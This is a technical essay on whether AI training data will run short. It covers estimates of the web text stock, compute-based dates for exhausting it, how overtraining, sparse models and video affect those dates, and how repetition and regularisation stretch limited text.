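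This inference assumes that only compute and text could run short. A lab can have plenty of both and still lack training tasks that can be scored automatically, as Redwood Research thought was the case in 2025. The inference also depends on the compute forecast. If budgets stopped growing, compute would remain the limiting input for longer.

The text in a stock also probably varies in usefulness. Developers use the best text first, so each further trillion tokens is probably a little worse than the one before. The shortage would therefore start before the stock runs out and get worse gradually, whereas a forecast in tokens shows no shortage until the last token is used. Scaling laws don't capture this decline in quality, because the experiments behind them draw every token from the same mixture.

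### How the 2024 study measured the stock

For the 2024 study, the team measured the web itself, using Google's index as a stand-in for everything that search engines can reach. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, but it reports how many results a search has. If a word occurs on 1% of the pages in a representative sample and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude, since Google's interface for programmers, which the team used, gives counts about twice as high as the ordinary search page does for the same word.

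The estimate of page length came from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that most public training sets draw on. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or some 1,750 tokens at about 4 bytes per token. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens for the indexed web. The team's simulation, which samples each quantity from its range, gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

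A second estimate, used to check the first, is based on people instead of pages. Judging by the user statistics of the big platforms, internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. The estimated total for all years, allowing for fewer users in the past, is 3,100 trillion tokens. This is an upper bound because it includes text behind logins, which search engines don't index. Common Crawl, at 130 trillion tokens, provides a lower bound.

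The growth of the stock is harder to estimate. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep adding pages. New pages may be replacing old ones, since 2 to 16% of links stop working each year, or Google may be keeping the index small to save money. The team settled on growth of 0 to 10% a year. Even 20% a year would change little, because over ten years it would make the stock about 2.5 times larger than 10% would, and training sets were growing by about that factor every year.

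### Why the quality distinction mattered less

The 2022 study assumed that good training text came mostly from curated collections. In 2023 a team led by Guilherme Penedo tested this by carefully filtering Common Crawl and removing duplicates. The remaining 5 trillion tokens made better training data than the curated collections. Another group found that models trained on a mix of web and curated text improved when the web's share rose to between 40 and 70%. Since ordinary web pages could no longer be treated as inferior, Villalobos and colleagues dropped the split into two stocks and asked what fraction of the web is worth keeping.

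They put that fraction at 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text, largely because one filtering experiment got its best results after discarding half of such a dataset. They then allowed for repetition, since a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text. In experiments, repeating text appeared to help as much as having 3 to 15 times as much unique text. They capped the factor at 5 because higher values would require many passes.

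Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and training on them repeatedly makes them equivalent to 300 to 500 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They explain the increase from the 2022 estimate of 10 trillion by two changes. Counting filtered web text as high-quality made the stock about five times larger, and allowing for repetition multiplied it by another two to five, which gives 100 to 250 trillion.

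Only about a third of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is distinct text, and the rest is the estimated value of training on that text more than once. A lab with a training set of 50 trillion distinct tokens has used a sixth of the effective stock, but perhaps half of all the good text on the indexed web.

The estimate leaves out private text. Facebook's users produce about 10 trillion tokens a year, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and people send some 165 trillion a year through messaging apps owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. All closed platforms and messaging apps together might hold about 2,000 trillion. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously breach users' privacy, and no single developer could get it all, because rival companies own the platforms.

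### Where the curves cross

The 2024 study again projected demand in two ways. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and at that pace they would reach 300 trillion in the first half of 2028.

The second projection starts from compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule a run that needs $D$ tokens takes about $0.3\,D^2$ FLOP, so the whole effective stock matches a run of

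$$0.3 \times (3\times10^{14})^2 = 2.7\times10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, which took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach that size in two and a half years, in January 2028. If they grow fourfold, they will reach it around June 2028. The combined projection of Villalobos and colleagues also has its median in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They pair their 300 trillion tokens with a larger run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, which under the rule goes with about 400 trillion tokens. The largest runs would take about five more months to reach that size.

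The stock estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, but this moves the date much less than one might expect.

| Effective stock | Matching run (FLOP) | Date if runs grow 4 to 5 times a year | Date if growth drops to 1.4 times after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | $3\times10^{27}$ | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | $2.7\times10^{28}$ | First half of 2028 | 2028 |
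| 1,000 trillion tokens | $3\times10^{29}$ | Mid-2029 to early 2030 | About 2033 |

As long as demand more than doubles every year, a stock ten times larger would last less than three years longer. The last column assumes that compute levels off after a run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028. On the central estimate, demand exceeds the stock just before then, so the slowdown in compute would come too late to prevent it. The slowdown would matter a good deal if the stock is at the upper end of the range.

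The first row describes the present, since Colossus 2 is already large enough for such a run.

These dates assume that all compute goes into pretraining. If half goes into reinforcement learning, which doesn't use web text, each crossing at the faster growth rates comes five or six months later.

### Overtraining and sparse models use text faster

The dates also depend on the 20-to-1 rule, which many developers ignore. At $r$ tokens per parameter, a training run that uses up a stock of $D$ tokens takes $6D^2/r$ FLOP. A lab that trains at five times the recommended ratio therefore needs only a fifth of the compute to use up the stock, and would do so about a year earlier.

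To see how far a company might want to go, Villalobos and colleagues wrote down a simple model of its profits. A company trains a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens and then sells $I$ tokens of output at a price $P$, measured in units of compute. Producing a token takes $2N$ operations, so the profit is

$$I\,(P - 2N) - 6ND.$$

The total compute for training the model and serving customers, $6ND + 2NI$, is fixed, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $I$ the number of tokens sold. Sales rise as the model improves and fall as the price $P$ rises, $I \propto L^{-q}P^{-h}$, where $L$ is the part of the loss that training can still remove. A smaller model lets the company charge less and sell more, but it needs more training text.

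The best ratio depends on how customers respond. With $q = 7$ and $h = 1.1$, customers care little about price, and the best ratio is close to 20. Raising $h$ to 2 makes it worthwhile to overtrain about fivefold. With $q = 10$ and $h = 2.4$, the best ratio grows with compute, and at $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP it is about 100 times the recommended one. The team chose these values to explore their effects and did not measure them. It projects that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock of text by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025.

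The design of recent models has the same effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Compute scales only with the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, so a developer can add experts without increasing the compute per token.

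In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied how this changes the best use of a compute budget. They trained mixture-of-experts models with different shares of inactive experts and fitted a surface to the losses. At every budget, a larger share of inactive experts lowered the loss. It also raised the best total number of parameters and lowered the best number of active ones. Since the budget is fixed, fewer active parameters leave compute for more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate set of runs at five compute budgets, using a different definition of sparsity.

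The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Read informally, the Apple team's charts suggest that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times the usual one when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. But some of those charts describe runs of $10^{20}$ FLOP, and a run that would use up the stock would take almost 300 million times as much compute. Developers may also have reasons to avoid the sparsest designs. Abnar and colleagues found that at the same pretraining loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they use less computation on each token. And if memory limits the total number of parameters, an intermediate share of inactive experts is best.

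The table applies each ratio to a stock of 300 trillion tokens, again starting from Grok 4 and assuming growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

| Tokens per active parameter | Example | Run that uses the stock (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The standard rule | $2.7\times10^{28}$ | First half of 2028 |
| 60 | One expert in eight active | $9\times10^{27}$ | Mid-2027 |
| 100 | Fivefold overtraining | $5.4\times10^{27}$ | Early 2027 |
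| 120 | One expert in 32 active | $4.5\times10^{27}$ | Around the start of 2027 |
| 400 | Recent open-weight models in 2025 | $1.35\times10^{27}$ | Early 2026 |
| 2,000 | Hundredfold overtraining | $2.7\times10^{26}$ | Before mid-2025 |

The figure of 400 tokens per parameter comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that recent open-weight models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters.

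The early dates in the lower rows are less alarming than they look, because companies can choose not to overtrain. A company without enough text to heavily overtrain a small model can use the same compute to train a larger one on the text it has. The larger model will be at least as good, but it will cost more to run. A text shortage would therefore raise running costs before it slowed progress.

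### Undertraining buys a few years

Beyond the crossing, a developer can train ever larger models on the same text, with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining. At first it works almost as well as having more text, because the model term $A/N^{\alpha}$ in the loss formula can still shrink while the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ stays fixed.

With the corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has about 0.023 of removable loss left, 0.013 from the model term and 0.011 from the data term. Ten times more compute, all spent on a larger model, lowers the loss as much as a 7-fold increase would if text were unlimited and the model and data could grow together. A hundred times more compute is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase of that balanced kind, and a thousand times more to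 only about a 46-fold one. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss only as much as a balanced increase of about 80-fold, because the data term would remain.

Villalobos and colleagues did the same exercise and concluded that undertraining could deliver the equivalent of up to another 100-fold increase in compute, though it would actually take a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase to get there. They expected this to sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years. That estimate assumes compute grows rapidly. If it grows only 1.4 times a year after 2028, even the first tenfold increase takes almost seven years, during which the lab loses little by having no new text. Such a lab would reach the plateau much later, but only because its compute was growing more slowly.

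These numbers come from extrapolating a formula based on models of up to 16 billion parameters to models a thousand times larger, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

### How large training sets have become

Two more years of data are now available to compare with the 2024 forecast, though only from companies that publish their token counts. If the historical trend had continued, the largest training sets would have held about 20 trillion tokens in spring 2025 and almost 60 trillion in mid-2026. In spring 2025, Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both well above the trend. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro, which is below the trend, and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash.

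V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, so its pretraining took about $10^{25}$ FLOP. For that much compute, the 20-to-1 rule gives less than 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used almost six times as many. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, was trained on about 11 times as many tokens as the rule gives for its compute.

All these models are much smaller than the largest closed ones, whose developers publish no token counts. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens under the rule. At V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would need about 240 trillion, most of the effective stock. Outsiders cannot tell where the leading labs fall between these two figures.

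OpenAI has published one indirect clue to the size of its training sets. According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 with 5.1 billion active parameters, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed and spent all that time on pretraining, the model was trained on between 100 and 200 trillion tokens, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The chips may have run at a different speed, and some of the hours may have gone into reinforcement learning. But if the estimate is roughly right, the largest training sets are several times larger than the disclosed ones.

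The disclosed token totals overstate how much of the stock of human text any of these models has used, because training sets also contain images, synthetic text and repeated passages. Few companies give a breakdown. The totals are still large compared with Common Crawl, the easiest source. If 10 to 40% of its 130 trillion tokens are worth keeping, it holds 13 to 52 trillion good ones, so a developer who needs 40 trillion distinct tokens may already have to use other sources too.

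### What developers can actually get

Common Crawl covers about 75 billion distinct pages, less than a third of the 250 billion in Google's index. To get more, a company has to crawl the web itself, and the stock estimate probably overstates how much it could collect. That estimate is based on what Google has indexed, adjusted only for quality and repetition. Site owners who want visitors have good reason to let in Google's search crawler but may still refuse crawlers that collect training data, so the indexed web is an upper limit for any company other than Google.

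Developers can also pay for text. DeepSeek lists public internet data and data licensed from third parties as its two main sources for pretraining. But as The Decoder notes, the V4 report names neither the datasets nor the licensors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek paid for.

Restrictions on access would have to be severe to change the date by much. At current growth rates, losing half the stock would bring it forward by less than a year, and doubling the stock would not delay it for long. But token counts may understate the damage, because publishers and specialist forums have the most to gain from charging for access, and their text is probably better than average. If they withdraw it, a developer loses few tokens but a good deal of quality, and perhaps coverage of some subjects.

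DeepSeek's training set also suggests that the company can get plenty of text and wants better text. According to The Decoder, the company concentrated on multilingual text, carefully selected scientific papers and technical reports, and examples of agents at work, and it filtered out mass-produced, software-generated web pages. These choices suggest that the web's growth in tokens is becoming a poor measure of growth in useful human writing.

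### Whether progress slowed when the 2022 study expected a shortage

The 2022 study's forecast of when training would use up high-quality text was accurate, judged by token counts. According to Epoch AI, the software company Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, in March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion, in April. Training sets thus passed the estimated high-quality stock of 10 trillion tokens within months of the study's median forecasts. But the study had defined high-quality text too narrowly, and no general shortage followed because filtered web pages turned out to be good enough.

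The study had also warned that progress might slow, and for a while at the end of 2024 it seemed to have slowed. Unnamed employees of leading labs told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A lack of good data was one obvious explanation. The year before, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 10% chance that insufficient data would stall scaling.

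Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers two other explanations for why labs held back from much larger training runs. Compute was scarce, so such a run would have tied up most companies' chips for months and forced them to train across several data centres, which is less efficient. Reasoning models also offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, which made them a better use of the available compute.

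The dataset sizes favour this second account. Alibaba increased its training set from 18 to 36 trillion tokens between September 2024 and the following spring, and Meta went from 15 to 40 trillion within a year. If text had been the limit in 2024, training sets should have stopped growing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the added text may have been worse or partly synthetic, and a lab short of good text might well add poor text.

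Models have continued to improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5.5 is about 8 points ahead of GPT-5. That is about the same as the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models in 2026. But some of the gains since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, so a rising index cannot show that there is still enough text for pretraining.

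The ratio of training tokens to active parameters is a more direct indicator of a text shortage. A lab that runs short of text will probably lower this ratio, since training a larger model is the obvious way to use more compute on the same text. DeepSeek raised it, from 400 in V3 to about 670 in V4-Pro.

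## Why images and video were expected to last longer than text

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the stock of images online would last well over a decade longer than the stock of high-quality text. They compared the image stock with the same two projections of demand that they used for text. The first extended the past growth of image datasets and gave a median date of 2046 for using up the stock, with a 90% interval from 2037 to 2062. The second was based on compute and gave late 2038, with an interval from 2032 to 2049, slightly earlier than the compute-based date for low-quality text.

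### How the study counted images

The study put the stock at 8 to 23 trillion images, growing by about 8% a year, while the largest training set held 3 billion. That range combined two very different estimates. The first started from the 3.2 billion pictures a day that people shared on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook in 2015. The study extrapolated this to 5 to 20 billion a day, then divided by 5 to 15 because people share the same picture several times. Adding video frames brought the stock to 9.5 trillion. The second estimate, from a market research firm, implied only 1.3 trillion.

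The published range can't be quite right, because its lower end, 8.11 trillion, is above the combined estimate's median of 4.4 trillion. The smaller of the two estimates is 1.3 trillion, so the team probably meant 0.811 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues said they had spent less time on images than on text, and suggested treating their estimate of the stock as a lower bound.

For the 2046 projection to hold, image datasets would have to grow faster than the study's own trend. They had doubled every 41.5 months, or grown about 22% a year, while text datasets had doubled every 15.8 months. At 22% a year, a set of 3 billion images would not catch up with the stock of images until the 2070s. Catching up by 2046 would require growth of about 45% a year. The team noted that a few recent models had used far more images than the trend implied, but couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend. The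 projection presumably gave some weight to that possibility, so the date depends heavily on how one interprets those few models.

### There was no separate date for video

The study treated video as a supply of images, counting each second of YouTube footage as one image and assuming that 10 to 50% of the footage was usable. This added 120 to 620 billion images a year, about two fifths of the yearly supply in the first estimate. The claim that video will last until the 2040s is therefore the image forecast applied to video. Sevilla gave no date for video in the Hear This Idea interview either, and mentioned YouTube only as a source of speech to transcribe.

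Sampling one image per second of video is reasonable because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) sampled their training video at the same rate in *Beyond Language Modeling*.

### Why vision models used so little of the stock

By the median estimate, the largest image dataset in 2022 contained about one in every 1,450 images online. Developers had little use for more images because they trained vision models with much less compute than language models. Until 2020, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts, according to Epoch AI, but language models then began using far more. Training ViT-22B, an image-recognition model from February 2023, took $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, while training GPT-4, released a month later, took about 110 times as much.

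Pure vision models never caught up with large language models. Developers instead added images to their language models, but in modest proportions. Images made up 10% to 40% of the training data in the examples Epoch AI collected for its 2024 study.

Images also contain far less to learn per byte than text. An uncompressed picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 197,000 bytes, but an efficient encoder can represent it with the equivalent of 22 text tokens. That is one token for every 9,000 bytes, compared with one for about every 4 bytes of text. At 22 tokens each, the 3 billion images in the largest dataset come to only 66 billion tokens, while the largest text datasets of the time held 2 trillion words.

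### How many tokens an hour of video yields

To turn a picture into tokens, an encoder describes it with entries from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer picks from a vocabulary. A longer list lets each entry carry more information. The efficient encoder uses 32 entries from a list of $2^{11}$, so each carries 11 bits. A typical text vocabulary has about $2^{16}$ entries, which makes 16 bits per token. The picture is therefore equivalent to

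$$32 \times \frac{11}{16} = 22 \text{ text tokens}.$$

Epoch AI's central guess was 22 tokens per image and 22 per second of video. At that rate, an hour of video yields $3{,}600 \times 22 = 79{,}200$ tokens, about as many as a short novel.

The number of tokens per image varies widely between encoders. Epoch AI's range runs from 2, based on a study of 32-by-32-pixel images, to 290, based on an encoder that keeps more detail. Meta's Chameleon model uses even more, at 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image. At that rate, an hour of video would yield 3.7 million tokens.

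The amount of video online is better known than the number of tokens in each second of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds (2.4 billion hours) in total. It rounds this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet, arguing that YouTube already accounts for 7% of all internet traffic. That argument is weak, since the other 93% could include a lot of video from other sites.

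*TubeCensus* (2026) provides a firmer minimum. It identified 106 million channels and sampled 34,000 of them, finding a weighted average of 46 videos per channel, so the channels it identified hold 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos. It estimates that this is 30 to 36% of YouTube, but that range comes from comparing its count with earlier estimates of the site's total, so the percentage doesn't independently confirm the 14 billion.

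Epoch AI's figure for images, also 10 trillion, is probably higher than the number developers can use. It comes from the roughly one trillion photos people take each year, many of which never leave their owners' phones.

The table applies each rate to 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It shows when the largest training run could use all of them if it trained on nothing else and followed the 20-to-1 rule. The calculation uses the 2022 study's assumption that the stock grows by 8% a year at first and more slowly later.

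| Tokens per image or second | Where the rate comes from | Tokens per hour of video | Visual stock (tokens) | Date if runs grow 4 to 5 times a year | Date if growth drops to 1.4 times after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI's lower bound | 7,200 | 40 trillion | 2025 | 2025 |
| 22 | Epoch AI's central guess | 79,200 | 440 trillion | Around 2029 | About 2033 |
| 100 | Epoch AI's high-end example | 360,000 | 2,000 trillion | 2031 | About 2047 |
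| 255 | OpenAI's charge for a GPT-4o image in 2024 | 918,000 | 5,100 trillion | 2032 or 2033 | 2050s |
| 1,024 | Chameleon | 3.7 million | 20,500 trillion | 2034 or 2035 | 2060s |

Encoding matters much more for images and video than the size of the stock does for text. If compute growth slows, going from 22 tokens to 255 moves the date by more than twenty years, far more than doubling the number of videos would. The 2046 date falls well within the last column, but only by coincidence, because the 2022 study extrapolated from small datasets for separate vision models. A frontier lab that put its whole budget into images and video could run out much sooner.

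The projected dates may also be too late if vision needs more data than the rule for text implies. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at fixed compute budgets and found that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". Their runs were small, but if the result holds at larger scales, developers will want more visual data for the same compute and will use up the stock earlier.

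More tokens per picture do not necessarily give a model more to learn, though. A developer can encode the same video at 22 or 1,024 tokens a second. The higher rate preserves fine detail that a video generator needs to produce sharp pictures, but a model can recognise a kitchen without it. The lower rows of the table are therefore a better guide to the computation needed to process video than to the amount of knowledge in it.

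### How far visual data could stretch the supply

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that images, video and audio would plausibly triple the data available for training by 2030. Its central estimates are closer to a doubling, with about 440 trillion tokens of images and video and 50 to 100 trillion of public audio added to about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web.

Doubling the data supports a training run with four times the compute, and tripling it supports one with nine times. The extra data would last one to one and a half years if compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and four to six and a half years if it grows by a factor of only 1.4.

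Epoch AI estimates that all kinds of data together will provide between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens in 2030. Its example for the top of the range starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video, counted at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes that this stock doubles by 2030, that filters discard 80% of it, and that models make ten passes over the rest. Two thirds of the total is visual, so the high estimate is useful for a language model only if visual tokens can substitute for text.

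### Whether pictures can do the work of text

The simplest way to get text from video is to transcribe the speech, but this wouldn't add much to the text already available. The 2022 study assumed that 5 to 50% of YouTube footage contains speech, at 9,000 words an hour. All 2.4 billion hours would then yield only 1 to 11 trillion words, while the indexed web holds about 100 trillion tokens of good text. Some of the speech may still be valuable, since a lecture or a repair video can explain things that nobody has written down.

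Training on the pictures themselves would help more if what a model learns from them carried over to language, and there is some reason to hope it does. Sevilla estimated in his interview that a child hears only about 140 million words before adulthood, thousands of times fewer than a language model reads. He agreed that other senses might partly explain how children learn from so few words. But people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be the main explanation.

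*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea directly. The team trained pairs of models on the same text and the same captioned images, in the same order, except that one model in each pair received the images and the other received blank placeholders of the same length. Removing the captioned images entirely would also have removed the captions, so the two models would have trained on different text. The team trained pairs at six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters, with 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text.

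Hiding the images made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. Across all the comparisons, it changed the loss by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average very close to zero. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also about the same. The images did help the models predict the text that accompanied them, and the benefit grew with compute. Hiding them raised the loss on that text by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and by 8.1% at the largest.

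The only sign of transfer was in spatial reasoning. The models trained on images did better on some spatial problems posed purely in text, most consistently in locating objects, navigating and planning a sequence of moves, and less consistently in geometry and physical common sense. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) had already reported better spatial reasoning in text after training on images, and the placeholder experiment makes it much more likely that the images themselves caused the improvement.

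Raw video gave a similar result. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted ordinary web text about as well as the first, or very slightly better, but did somewhat worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text. The video therefore had little effect on text prediction, whereas another 520 billion tokens of text would, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, have reduced the part of the loss due to limited data by about 22%.

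That model had separate blocks of parameters for processing text and images, which may have limited both transfer and interference between the two. The experiments were also small. The largest run by Wu and colleagues used about $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, about 85,000 times less than Grok 4.

Perhaps more importantly, text was plentiful in both experiments. A lab running out of text will have to choose between more video and a fifth or tenth pass over the same text, and video might look better in that comparison. But on the present evidence, visual data would mostly add visual and spatial skills, and would postpone a text shortage by far less than the year or more estimated by counting tokens. Epoch AI similarly warned in 2024 that such data might do little for reasoning.

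Developers have good reasons to train on images and video. A model that works in a web browser has to understand what is on the screen, and people will pay for systems that generate video. But the chips that process images and video are unavailable for text, so heavy use of video could slow the growth of text training before text runs out.

### What video generators and robots are short of

Training Meta's video generator Movie Gen, from October 2024, took $1.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Llama 3.1 405B, released three months earlier, took 24 times as much. If Movie Gen had followed the 20-to-1 rule, it would have needed about 2.3 trillion tokens. At 22 tokens per second of video, that is just over 1% of the footage on YouTube, and a more detailed encoding would make the share smaller. Video models have probably grown since, but even one trained with 100 times as much compute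 would need only ten times as much video.

Access to the footage is the more likely problem. Most of the video in Epoch AI's count is on YouTube, which belongs to Google, so every other developer depends on a rival's site. Many of the images in the 2022 estimate were sent in private messages on WhatsApp and Snapchat. Professional film and photography are probably better training material than the average upload, and their owners can afford to sue. Restrictions would therefore reduce the quality of developers' training data more than its volume, as with publishers' restrictions on text.

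Ordinary footage lacks some of the information robots need. A video of someone pouring tea shows how the cup and the pot move, but it doesn't record how hard the hand grips or what signals a robot's motors would need to repeat the movement. More chips would not supply this missing information. OpenVLA, a robot-control model from June 2024, took only $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so the compute used to train Grok 4 could have trained it about 4,500 times.

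Ordinary video may reduce the number of action recordings that developers need. Tong and colleagues also studied world models, which predict how a scene will look after a given action. They wrote navigation commands as text and had their model predict the next view. The model learned to do this mostly from general training on data such as video, and much less from recordings of navigation. If the same is true of other physical tasks, a robot could learn from YouTube how objects behave and would need action recordings mainly to learn how its own movements affect them.

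Navigation is an easy case, however. A few words can describe a left turn, but not the changing pressure of several fingers on a wet glass. For tasks like holding that glass, companies may have to pay people to operate robots by hand, or put many robots to work and record what they do. As an example of the second approach, Villalobos and colleagues suggested in 2022 that widespread self-driving cars would produce an unprecedented amount of road video. Those cars can also record their own steering and braking, so the supply of action recordings would grow with the number of cars in use.

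## Making the text stock go further: repetition, synthetic text and data-efficient training

Images and video add little to what a model learns about language, so a lab that runs short of text will have to get more out of the text it has. It can train on the same text again, have models rewrite it, or change the training method so the model learns more from each token. All three use compute in place of data, which makes sense while compute grows faster than text. They differ in how much compute they need to match the effect of more human text.

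### What another pass is worth

Most estimates of the value of repetition go back to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same web text. In one comparison, they used the same compute to train two models of 8.7 billion parameters, one on four passes over 44 billion tokens and the other on one pass over 178 billion. The repeated text raised the loss by only 0.5%.

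The team fitted a formula in which repeated text loses its value exponentially. With $U$ distinct tokens and $p$ passes, the training set is worth

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-(p-1)/15}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text and 16 passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The sixteenth pass adds only about 38% as much as the same amount of fresh text would.

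The formula overestimates the benefit of repetition at high pass counts. Models that see the same text too often start to overfit, memorising it and getting worse at predicting other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula. The underlying data are also limited. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls them the only public grid of runs with repeated passes, and 214 of the 232 settings were run only once.

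In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained models for a single pass on datasets of different sizes to find how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeated text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

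If each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five passes are worth $1 + 4 \times \tfrac12 = 3$ times the distinct text, and ten are worth 5.5 times. The older formula gives 4.5 and 7.8. About a quarter of the runs with repeated text that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, a result the older formula cannot produce.

Villalobos and colleagues already included a factor of two to five for repetition in their estimate of a 300-trillion-token stock, so applying it again would count repetition twice. The new measurements support that range, although they come from models with at most 361 million parameters.

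Larger models also benefit from fewer passes over the same text. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. A larger model has less distinct text per parameter and overfits sooner. In their fitted results for half a billion tokens, the lowest loss came from a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. Using more compute than that, for either parameters or passes, made the model worse. Such a limit would rule out much of the undertraining that Villalobos and colleagues counted on, but Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and a different recipe can change the limit.

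Muennighoff's team also tried filling the gap with code and found that Python could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on 19 language tasks. In principle, that doubles the supply. But the 2022 stock estimate put all public code at no more than 4.2 trillion words, far too little to double 100 trillion tokens of good text.

### How repetition changes filtering

A lab that can repeat text can also be choosier about it. In another of the 2023 experiments, the team trained models on 84 billion tokens, drawn from about 178 billion tokens of web text. They kept the quarter of the text that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Almost two passes over this quarter gave better results than one pass over unfiltered text. Removing overlapping passages, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes, did not help. The team recommended filtering only noisy datasets.

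Strict filtering helps only while a training run makes few passes over the remaining text. As compute grows and the supply of text does not, runs will make more passes, and at some point a model should learn more from a first pass over mediocre text than from a tenth pass over good text. The 60 to 90% of deduplicated web text that the stock estimate leaves out is therefore a low-quality reserve of training data.

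### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get with unlimited compute. Their baseline was the usual training method, with the best model size and number of passes over the data they could find. The baseline's loss stopped improving at 3.75.

They first increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was 30 times the usual one. With this change, results kept improving as models got bigger. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

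They then trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and orderings, and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together matched the baseline trained on 3.75 times as much text. They estimated a factor of 5.17 by extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, but that estimate rests on curves fitted to other curves. Both gains are in addition to those from repetition, because the baseline also made several passes over its text.

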